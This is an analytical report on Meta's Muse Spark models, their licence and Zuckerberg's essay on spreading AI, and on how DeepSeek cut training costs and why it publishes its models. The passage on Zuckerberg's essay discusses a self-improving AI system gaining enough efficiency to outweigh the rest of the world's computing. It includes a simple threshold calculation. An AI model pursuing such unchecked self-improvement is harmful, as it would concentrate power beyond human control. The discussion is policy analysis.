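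Meta also announced that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick, its main model of the year before, with less than a tenth of the computing. Maverick's model card lists 2.4 million H100 hours, so the new methods would need fewer than 240,000 to match it, costing perhaps $360,000 to $710,000. This estimate covers only matching Maverick, whereas Meta used the efficiency gain to build Spark, a far more capable model. The comparison also leaves out the much larger Llama 4 model that Meta used to help train Maverick.

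In July Meta opened a paid API with an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, another DeepLearning.AI article, reports that among models of similar ability only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost less to run, and quotes Zuckerberg describing other labs' prices as "very extreme". Meta also offers a discount on the next version to customers who let it train on what they send and receive. *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor*, a listing by the software company Vercel, gives the discounted price as 10 cents per million input tokens and 20 cents per million output tokens, well below the normal price. Meta receives neither payment nor data from people who run published weights elsewhere.

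### Reopening, one version behind

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights, and promised a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated this as one more attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy. The larger model arrived nine weeks later, after Meta had released two stronger systems.

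| Date in 2026 | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed, API for selected partners |
| July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed, paid API |
| August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first, paid API |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open weights, Apache 2.0 licence |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open | Open weights, Muse Model License |

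There was some confusion about which version of Muse Spark Meta had opened. Muse Spark Open arrived after version 1.3 but scored below it, and many observers suspected that safety training had damaged the open model. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, thinks it far more likely that Meta opened version 1.2, since Wang had announced that plan in August and the open model is only one point below 1.2 on an independent index of AI ability. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) supports this. Meta created PyTorch, an AI programming framework. When Meta launched version 1.3, it would not say whether it would ever open the weights, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

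Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active for each token. It runs on two linked Apple desktop computers with 512 GB of memory each. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 GB, too much for one machine. Apple's chips read memory at 1.2 terabytes a second, so reading 42 GB of active weights takes about 35 milliseconds. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one person but not for an office. Zuckerberg, who had complained about Apple in 2024, publicly thanked the company for its help.

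Meta's claim to have the best American open model is well founded. *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) reports that in Meta's own tests, the model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, while the American open models Inkling and Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 31.1 and 27.2. It also beat every listed rival at choosing and using software tools. But at coding it scored 76.4, behind the Chinese model Kimi K3 at 85 and two other Chinese models. Lambert places it behind the best Chinese open models overall, and estimates that its release and one from the start-up Reflection together roughly halved the gap.

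Competition with China was part of the motive. Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants that work centred in the United States, though he would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's model, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. He also told reporters that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Three days before the open release, Meta had launched Wonder and Wonder Full, which it considers equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic (*Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Meta therefore gave up little by opening Spark 1.2, because customers who wanted its best model still had to come to Meta, much as OpenAI's customers still had to go to OpenAI for its best model after gpt-oss.

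### What the Muse licence asks for

The licence lets developers adapt the model and build it into their software for free, but this free use is subject to a revenue threshold. Riley reports that a company selling the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month and counts revenue from the company's whole business. Meta's announcement mentions only "limited commercial terms". On either account, the threshold reaches hosting companies of ordinary size, whose sales compete with Meta's own API, whereas Llama 2's threshold kept the weights from a few giant competitors. Lambert notes that other developers use such terms to get a share of hosting revenue.

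Lambert also objects that the licence requires "Built with Muse" branding, a rule that almost nobody obeyed for earlier models, and that its conditions extend to the model's outputs. Developers cannot be sure whether it is safe to train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open. This fits badly with Zuckerberg's August essay, which defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Riley adds that the licence rules out military and critical-infrastructure uses. In his essay, Zuckerberg wanted AI labs to help harden critical infrastructure and argued that spreading cybersecurity skills makes everyone safer. Taken literally, the licence would stop an electricity company from using the model to secure its grid.

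Kitson suggests that Meta's open releases take advantage of the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements. That may help to explain Glimmer but does little to explain Spark Open. The exemption does not apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. At roughly six operations per active parameter per token, a model with 42 billion active parameters reaches that threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, before any reinforcement learning. Even below the threshold, a licence with a revenue gate would probably not count as open source under the Act.

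Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the model would have to work without the filters on Meta's own servers, and reported "strong safeguards". OpenAI had tried to train away the safeguards in gpt-oss, but Meta's announcement does not report a similar test. Meta said that Spark Open met its thresholds for release and gave detailed results in a model card, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report. The report would have been more useful before the release, since the model surpassed every earlier American open model.

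### The balance-of-power argument

On the day it released Glimmer, Meta published *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of more than 6,000 words in which Zuckerberg makes his broader case for spreading AI. He begins by arguing that the hope of developers perfecting a single, benevolent superintelligence is mistaken in principle. People want incompatible things, so any single system has to favour some people's values over others'. He would rather rely on the ability of others with comparable power to resist, which is what restrains people now.

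He gives the example of lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases without deserving to, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. He reasons the same way about hacking. A single owner of superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had it, people would use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems. He cites the attack on Hugging Face, where the defenders turned to an open model. Criminals would have these tools too, but he expects the police, the armed forces and other defenders to have more computing power and so get more out of the same models.

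The 2024 letter contained an early version of this argument, that institutions with more computing power could keep bad actors in check as long as everyone had models of a similar generation. Publishing model weights helps meet that condition because it spreads a model's abilities beyond the developer's control. Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Kitson contrasts this view with Meta's practice of keeping its best models closed. The two conflict only partly, because a lab that lets the public use a closed model through an API has not kept it entirely for itself.

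The timing of the release is harder for Meta to explain, because by Zuckerberg's own measure the company keeps the most valuable part of its lead. He writes that in AI even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". Meta released the weights of Spark 1.2 more than two months after it began offering the same version as a service, and by then it had two better generations of its own.

He takes the danger of concentration furthest when he discusses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own design and then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A lab that devotes no computing to this will fall behind the labs that do. But a self-improving system might find ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and with only a small part of the world's computers it could then outweigh everyone else put together. The size of that part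 follows from simple arithmetic. Let *f* be the system's share of the world's computing and *k* its gain in efficiency, and suppose nobody else shares in the gain. The system has more effective computing than the rest of the world when

> *f* × *k* > 1 − *f*, which is the same as *f* > 1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

With *k* at 100, the threshold is just under 1%, and a tenfold gain would raise it to about 9%. Low-cost training helps smaller developers catch up elsewhere, but here it could let one system pull ahead, provided its owner or the system itself keeps the methods private.

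Zuckerberg sees two ways to prevent this. One is for several labs to reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems could check each other, though he doesn't want to count on any of them being benevolent. The other is for Meta, its competitors and cloud companies to build enough computing capacity to use some for self-improvement while ordinary users direct a large majority of it.

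By his own numbers, this second remedy is not enough by itself. Suppose a lab gives 20% of its computing to a self-improving system and 80% to its users. If the system becomes 100 times as efficient and the users' models do not improve, the system has 25 times as much effective computing as all the users together. The split matters much less than how quickly the improvements reach everyone else. Open weights could help, since a published model contains many of its developer's improvements, but only if the developer publishes quickly. Zuckerberg promises to resume releasing "some" open models but does not commit to releasing them quickly.

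### What the critics reply

Several critics think the essay mainly serves Meta. 404 Media, a technology news site, describes it as a defence against the backlash to AI and to the company's own conduct, and *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a commentary by a software consultant, calls it "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". The second charge has some basis, because the essay's proposed safeguard against a runaway system requires Meta and its peers to build more data centres. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and the concentration of power would be a danger regardless of Meta's commercial interests.

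Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* argues that access to AI is not the same as power over it. Most of the essay is about personal agents, AI assistants that Meta would supply to billions of people. Zuckerberg promises a private mode in which even Meta could not read a user's data, but the company would still decide what the agent can do and which model it runs on. If Meta changed the agent, the change would affect all its users at once, and they could do little to resist. Open-weight models give users more power than these agents would, because a user can keep a model that its developer has abandoned. In practice, this protects people who can afford the hardware or pay an independent host.

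Zuckerberg also argues that by the time billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, the industry will have aligned them with people's interests, because nobody would adopt an agent they couldn't trust. But people adopt products for convenience and can misjudge them, as the history of social media suggests. An agent could also serve its owner faithfully while harming someone else. The essay leaves that problem to law, safety limits and the resistance of other people's agents.

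That resistance is least dependable in biology. A software company can send out a fix within hours of learning about a flaw, but a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. Zuckerberg recognises that biology needs separate treatment and proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new medicines. He also points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have. This is some reassurance, but the work required scarce expertise during that period, and OpenAI's High threshold concerns whether a model can replace that expertise. Zuckerberg writes that the strategy should change if harmful cases do appear. Meta could then alter a hosted model the same day, but it could not withdraw Muse Spark Open.

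Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" in Fortune (2026). He asks governments to bring about a pause in advanced AI development so that the effort can go into controllable tools. He and Zuckerberg disagree about whether competing superintelligent systems would restrain one another on people's behalf or leave people with little say over any of them. Zuckerberg also fears that delaying American releases by even a month could let foreign developers take the lead. He would give the government early versions of each model during training, so that it could fix weaknesses in important systems without delaying the release.

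Zuckerberg accepts that no one person should decide how superintelligence is released, and he gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for new models and to review whether each release meets them. This is a modest check on him, because he controls a majority of shareholder votes and can replace the directors. Muse Spark Open was the first large open model Meta released after that promise. Meta announced that the model had met the company's thresholds but did not mention a review by the board.

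## How DeepSeek lowered the cost of training

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, in 2023, and his hedge fund, High-Flyer, was its only backer until 2026. In December 2024 DeepSeek published the weights of V3, which outperformed every other open model in the company's own tests. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. DeepSeek describes its methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can check much of the reduction in chip-hours with simple arithmetic.

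### Using fewer weights for each token

The largest saving comes from the mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion weights but activates only 37 billion for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 specialised experts and one shared expert that processes every token. A small component called a router scores the 256 for each token and picks the top eight. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its weights for every token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) puts the training computation at 250 billion operations per token for V3, about a tenth of the 2,448 billion for Llama.

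Routers tend to send more tokens to some experts than to others. If most tokens go to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle and the experts on them learn little. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse because it competes with the goal of predicting text. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different solution. After each training step, the software slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones. The adjustment changes which experts receive a token but not how much their outputs count. DeepSeek also kept a very small penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

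### Compressing the memory of earlier text

A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. The software stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token in every layer so that it doesn't have to recompute them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and can fill a chip's memory.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model in 2024, compresses the keys and values into a much shorter set of numbers. The cache holds only that set and a small record of each token's position. The model learns the compression during training. According to Zhao and colleagues, V3 needs 70 KB of cache per token and Llama 3.1 405B needs 516 KB. A text of 128,000 tokens therefore takes up about 9 GB with V3 and 66 GB with Llama, which is most of an 80 GB chip's memory.

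This does little to reduce the cost of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict existing text, because the model does not need the cache there. It helps when the model generates text, so it mainly saves on inference but also makes reinforcement learning cheaper. V3 also learns to predict one token further ahead than usual. Because the extra prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, V3 generates text 1.8 times as fast.

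### Eight-bit arithmetic and overlapping communication

DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which take up half as much memory as the usual 16-bit ones. In theory they also double the speed, although Denain and Wu assume a factor of only 1.5.

Eight bits can represent only 256 values. If a large group of numbers contains one extreme value, scaling the group to fit it leaves the small numbers almost indistinguishable. DeepSeek therefore scaled the signals passing through the network in groups of 128, and the weights in blocks of 128 by 128, so an extreme value affects only its own group. DeepSeek's Nvidia H800 chips also add up the products of 8-bit numbers imprecisely. In a test on sums of 4,096 terms, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms.

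DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In trial runs on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of its value under 16-bit training.

Communication was another problem, because the experts are spread over many chips and tokens constantly have to travel between them. The H800 made this slower, because Nvidia had cut the speed of the links between neighbouring chips from 900 to 400 GB a second to comply with American export rules. In V3's training, communication took about as long as computation, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

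DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, avoids most of the waiting by working on two batches of data at once. While a chip computes for one batch, it sends and receives data for the other. This requires a second copy of the weights in memory and uses 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. DeepSeek also changed the model to reduce traffic between machines. A token's eight experts could otherwise be on eight different machines, so DeepSeek limited the router to choosing experts on at most four. The token crosses the slow network once for each machine, and faster links inside the machine pass it to the experts there.

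### Training reasoning without a second model

After pretraining, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. The standard algorithm for this, PPO, trains a second model alongside the first to estimate how good an answer is likely to be. The second model is usually about as large as the first, so training needs much more memory and computation.

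*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced an alternative called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model answers the same question many times, and the software compares each answer's reward with the average of the group:

> Advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a maths problem 16 times and gets it right four times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. A program can check the answers to maths problems, so this training doesn't need another model to judge them.

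GRPO reduces the number of models in memory from three to two but often needs far more answers per question, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all 16 answers to a question are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and those answers do not improve the model. The method suits DeepSeek because latent attention and the mixture of experts make answers cheap to generate.

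### Rebuilding the $5.6 million

DeepSeek's figure for V3 has three parts:

> 2,664,000 hours of pretraining + 119,000 hours of extending the model to longer texts + 5,000 hours of post-training = 2,788,000 H800 hours
>
> 2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

The $2 is an assumed rental price. It makes the total easy to compare with other models' totals, but it does not show what DeepSeek paid for its chips.

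DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.664 million GPU-hours is believable. At six operations per active parameter per token, training 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. To finish in the reported time, each chip has to average 343 trillion operations a second. That is about 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 17% of its peak in 8-bit, and neither is remarkable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used somewhat different assumptions and predicted about 2.5 million hours. Its cost estimate of $2.9 million is much lower than DeepSeek's only because it implies a price of about $1.16 per GPU-hour. These checks show that DeepSeek could have trained V3 in the time it reported, but they can't prove that it used no more.

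The same calculation explains the gap between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama ÷ V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 405 billion | 37 billion | 10.9 |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion | 1.05 |
| Training operations | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 11.5 |
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.66 million (H800, pretraining) | 11.6 |
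| Operations per chip per second | 341 trillion | 343 trillion | 1.0 |

Almost the whole difference comes from the number of active parameters, since DeepSeek's chips did about as much useful work per second as Meta's. The 8-bit arithmetic and the overlapping of communication with computation let DeepSeek reach that speed even though the H800 has slower links than the H100 and a mixture of experts needs much more communication than a dense model. Meta could have had most of the saving by using a mixture of experts without these techniques, but it chose a dense design because it considered that more stable to train.

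Training R1 to reason cost much less than training V3. In September 2025, *Nature* published an expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) with a table of training costs, again priced at $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental version, 5,000 to create training examples and 41,000 to train R1 itself, for a total of 147,000 hours, or $294,000. This training raised the score on AIME, an American school mathematics contest, from 39.2% with V3 to 79.8% with R1, level with OpenAI's o1.

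Building R1 cost about $5.9 million, including the cost of V3, whose base model R1 started from. Some readers took the price to be $294,000, but that figure covers only the training added to the base model. A developer without a base model as good as V3's could not have got the same result for that amount.

### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek wrote in the V3 report that its stated training cost excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out staff, data preparation and inference, as any final-run cost does. Less obviously, it omits the cost of training an R1-series reasoning model, whose outputs V3 learned from during its 5,000 GPU hours of post-training.

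The R1 figure also excludes the cost of the people who rewrote and checked training examples, and of the experiments DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters.

Outside estimates of the full cost vary widely. If V3's final run took the same share of research computing that Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, DeepSeek's total would have been between $25 million and $58 million. Lambert suggested in early 2025 that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost $500 million or even more than $1 billion. In January 2025, the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. It put the cost of the servers at $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at another $944 million.

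Most of the disagreement is about how many chips DeepSeek had. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would cost $36 million a year, while renting the 50,000 that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had would cost $876 million. Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek designed its training network for up to 16,384 chips but installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints", though the company may have had others elsewhere. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May 2026, Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 chips of that generation, most of them newly delivered. Nobody has confirmed the transcript's figures. They would be closer to SemiAnalysis's estimate if many of the 50,000 were H20s, a much weaker export model, but DeepSeek would still have had fewer chips in 2025 than SemiAnalysis thought.

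None of these estimates makes the V3 figure false, since DeepSeek said what it covered.

### The market reaction

Many investors missed that explanation. On 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and the Nasdaq Composite fell by 3.1%. Nvidia lost about $590 billion in value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. The V3 report had been public for a month, but since then R1 had matched o1 and DeepSeek's free app had risen to the top of Apple's American download chart.

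Investors compared the cost of renting chips for DeepSeek-V3's final training run with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending on data centres, which last for years and also serve users. A fairer comparison would have been with another model's final training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Headlines implied that American models cost hundreds of times as much as V3. Amodei gave no exact figure, but his account suggests that the gap was perhaps five or ten times.

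The market also seems to have assumed that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Developers can instead spend the savings on larger models, and Nvidia was worth more than $4 trillion by July. The misreading of DeepSeek's budget has lasted longer, and in April Fortune (2026) still wrote that V3 and R1 had reached frontier performance on "a relatively tiny budget".

### Sparse attention and the V4 models

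DeepSeek's later work concentrates on long texts, which agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) produce in large amounts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes sparse attention, which avoids most of this work. A small, fast indexer scores all the earlier tokens for relevance, and the main model then applies attention to only the 2,048 with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is about one token in 63. The indexer still scores every earlier token, but its calculations are much simpler.

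DeepSeek adapted an existing version of V3 rather than training a new model. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to prioritize the same tokens as ordinary attention. It then trained the whole model on 944 billion more tokens with the selection switched on. At V3's rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, this second stage would cost about $340,000, but that is probably an underestimate because the rate comes from training on shorter texts. The sparse model scored about as well as its predecessor, and four points higher in one independent test on long documents.

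Pretraining cost has also become a less useful measure of total training cost as post-training has grown. V3's post-training took 0.2% as many hours as its pretraining. R1's reasoning training took about 5.5% as many hours as V3's pretraining, and for V3.2 DeepSeek budgeted more than 10% of the pretraining cost for post-training.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, in a large version called Pro and a smaller one called Flash. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how some layers merge every four tokens into one entry before the indexer selects entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens and use all the resulting entries, which number only about 7,800 for a million-token text. Each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that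 V3.2 needs, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters.

DeepSeek's account of V4's pretraining gives the number of tokens but not the chip-hours or cost. The estimates below assume that DeepSeek's chips ran at the same effective speed as for V3 and cost $2 an hour. They include *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a model DeepSeek published in September.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Chip-hours | Cost of pretraining |
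|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.7 million (reported) | $5.3 million |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.0 million | $4.0 million |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 7.9 million | $15.7 million |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 3.5 million | $7.0 million |

These are rough figures, and V4's true cost may well be higher. V3's training never had to restart from an earlier point, but V4's had sudden jumps in error. DeepSeek contained them with a method that slows training by about 20% while it is on. Still, the table shows a gain in efficiency. The V4-Flash base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks with about a third of the active parameters. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash's base model is about as good as V4-Pro's, which on these assumptions cost more than twice as much to train. The company credits better data as well as the new design.

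Sparse attention might limit what a model can do. *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* (2026) raises this possibility, noting that open models fell further behind closed ones at about the time their developers adopted it. The timing is weak evidence. DeepSeek had already described the gap as widening in December 2025, when most open models still used ordinary attention, and it named ordinary attention as one of the causes. Outsiders also don't know what kind of attention the leading closed models use.

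### Huawei's part in V4

According to Fortune, DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips to train V4. The technology site Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 had avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. Shares in SMIC, which manufactures the Ascend chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong.

DeepSeek's technical account reports testing a new method of overlapping communication with computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips, where it made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use, but it does not name the chips used for pretraining. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that four Chinese chipmakers had their products ready to run V4 on the day of its release. Running a finished model on a new chip is much easier than training one, because training needs thousands of chips to work together without errors for weeks.

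Liang's reported remarks to investors a month later also make a complete break with Nvidia seem unlikely. He wanted to spend the company's new money on Nvidia chips as fast as he could buy them. He expected to use Huawei's chips too, but estimated that four of them were needed to match one of Nvidia's best. Huawei's chips probably did some of the work on V4, but the claim that they did all of it needs better evidence.

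### Skill and scarcity

Some of DeepSeek's methods are responses to American export controls. Its engineers sent each token to at most four machines and wrote their own communication software because the H800's links were slow. A lab with unrestricted H100s would have had less reason to do either. According to the leaked transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek's resources had also limited the size of its models, and that he did not think they were large enough. He hoped the next generation would activate 150 to 250 billion parameters, three to five times as many as V4-Pro.

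Chip scarcity cannot fully explain DeepSeek's savings, because other Chinese labs faced the same export controls and did not produce a model like V3. The two largest savings came from the mixture of experts and latent attention, which would make training or running a model cheaper on any hardware. Scarcity also slows research, since a lab with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. DeepSeek dealt with this by testing each method on small models, adjusting it briefly on larger ones, and then combining everything in a single full-size run. This approach requires researchers who can judge which results from small models will hold at scale.

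Amodei argued that V3 would normally have cost about eight times less than the best American models of several months earlier, because training costs had been falling about fourfold a year across the industry and V3 was somewhat weaker than those models. He still credited DeepSeek with real advances in managing the KV cache and in pushing the mixture of experts further than others had. His argument supports the export controls he favours, but the comparison with Llama partly confirms it, since most of the saving over Meta came from a type of design that others already used.

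Most plausibly, the chip shortage determined which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on, and their skill determined whether they solved them. The shortage gave them a strong reason to economise on computation in 2024, when Meta had enough chips to train a dense model with 405 billion parameters. It has not made them prefer small models, since V4-Pro took about three times as much computation to pretrain as V3.

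### Whether rivals could copy the savings

DeepSeek published the equations behind its methods and much of the code. It released its software for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts, and later the Nvidia version of V4's overlapping method. This let rivals quickly copy many of its methods. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), published within two months of the V3 report, presents a way to add latent attention to existing models. Moonshot built Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on much the same architecture as V3. According to *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs*, the major families of open-weight models were using DeepSeek's kind of sparse attention by November 2026.

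It is harder to tell how much American labs borrowed from DeepSeek. Meta switched to a mixture-of-experts design with Llama 4 in April 2025, and OpenAI used one for gpt-oss, but Google researchers had developed the approach years earlier and Mistral had released an open model based on it in 2023. Closed developers could also have adopted DeepSeek's methods without disclosing it.

Some of the savings are hard for other developers to reproduce. DeepSeek wrote its communication software for one type of chip in one network, and a company with different machines would have to redo much of the work. The papers describe the training data only in general terms, although DeepSeek credits data for part of V4.1-Flash's efficiency. In the transcript, Liang tells investors that half of his most important researchers were labelling data, and a rival cannot obtain that work by downloading the model. A developer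 that has just trained a dense model gains nothing until its next training run.

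## Why DeepSeek publishes its models while pursuing AGI

Liang has said since 2023 that DeepSeek exists to build AGI, yet the company publishes its weights and methods and charges little to run its models. He defended this approach in two interviews and apparently again on 20 May 2026, in a four-hour online meeting with DeepSeek's first outside investors. He thinks publishing makes DeepSeek more likely to reach AGI, mainly because it helps hold the research team together and keeps the company out of distracting fights.

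### The interviews of 2023 and 2024

Before DeepSeek had released any model, Liang described his plans to 于 (2023) in *The Madness of High-Flyer*. He wanted to study AGI out of curiosity and would start with language models, because he suspected that human thinking is largely a language process. He expected to publish most of the results and to let even small apps use the models cheaply. He doubted that anyone could build a crushing technical lead soon, since the field rested on published papers and code. He admitted that he probably couldn't find a commercial reason for basic research. Venture capitalists wanted products and a way to sell their stakes, so High-Flyer paid for the work instead. Liang therefore had no outside shareholders to object when he gave the results away.

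In July 2024 an interviewer asked Liang what would stop rivals from copying latent attention, which DeepSeek had just published. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he replied that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes this fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy had not stopped others from catching up. He said DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team, which gains know-how with each project. A rival can read how something works and still need time and money to reproduce it. Liang also said that DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek would not become closed-source.

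Liang's claim that DeepSeek loses nothing by publishing is too strong, given how quickly other developers took up its designs. His claim that openness helps DeepSeek recruit is plausible but hard to check. He also said good researchers came because DeepSeek worked on the hardest problems, and a closed lab pursuing AGI can offer that too.

He also wanted DeepSeek to help create a technical community in China, with other companies building products on its models. He thought Chinese chips struggled partly because no such community had grown up around them.

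### The price war of 2024

By then, DeepSeek's low prices had forced its competitors to respond. When it released V2 in May 2024, running the model cost about 1 yuan per million tokens, which ChinaTalk puts at a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of GPT-4 Turbo's. Five days later, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, cut the price of an entry-level model. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

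Liang said he had not meant to start a price war or take anyone's users. DeepSeek's new design had lowered its costs, and he had set a price slightly above them. He had not expected larger companies, whose costs were much higher, to sell at a loss. Their response shows that a low price gives little protection against rivals that can subsidise AI from other businesses. DeepSeek was better placed than most start-ups to survive a price war because, by the interviewer's account, it was profitable at the new price.

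### The leaked transcript

The evidence for what Liang told investors in 2026 is weaker. A transcript of the meeting leaked in July, and according to the personal blog kuber.studio, it is a machine transcription of an audio recording. The full Chinese text, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文*, opens with a notice that neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed it. Some sentences break off, and Liang appears to discuss "V3.2 Flash", a model missing from DeepSeek's list of releases. An English version from the Chinese technology site 36Kr is worse because it multiplies the funding figures by ten and garbles a line about open source.

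The transcript is probably genuine in substance. Fan and Li could not verify it in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026), but their sources said that DeepSeek had suspended its second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks to investors. They also report that he promised in at least one investor meeting to keep developing open models. His general positions match the earlier interviews, so they deserve more trust than the figures, which nobody outside the meeting can check.

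### Restraint as a strategy

In the transcript, Liang suggests that AI might eventually account for a tenth of the world's economic output, which is too much for any company to keep for itself. He argues that a company that wants 5% will lose to one that accepts 1%, which will lose to one that accepts 0.1%, and so on until the share is too small to live on. He would rather give up some profit to raise DeepSeek's chance of building AGI, since even a small share of the proceeds would be enormous.

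He describes keeping the team together as DeepSeek's only core interest, and says that if nobody leaves, the company will certainly reach AGI sooner or later. Open release and low prices help keep staff because they are proud of both. When DeepSeek cut one model's price to a quarter, he recalls, people cheered in the company's group chat. He credits the mission with keeping the team together, but also says that the 2026 funding round greatly reduced the risk of people leaving, because employees received valuable share options.

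Restraint also gives other companies less reason to oppose DeepSeek. Liang says he would help even Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot reproduce DeepSeek's results, if his staff had the time. DeepSeek's MIT licence sets no conditions based on a user's revenue, unlike Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.

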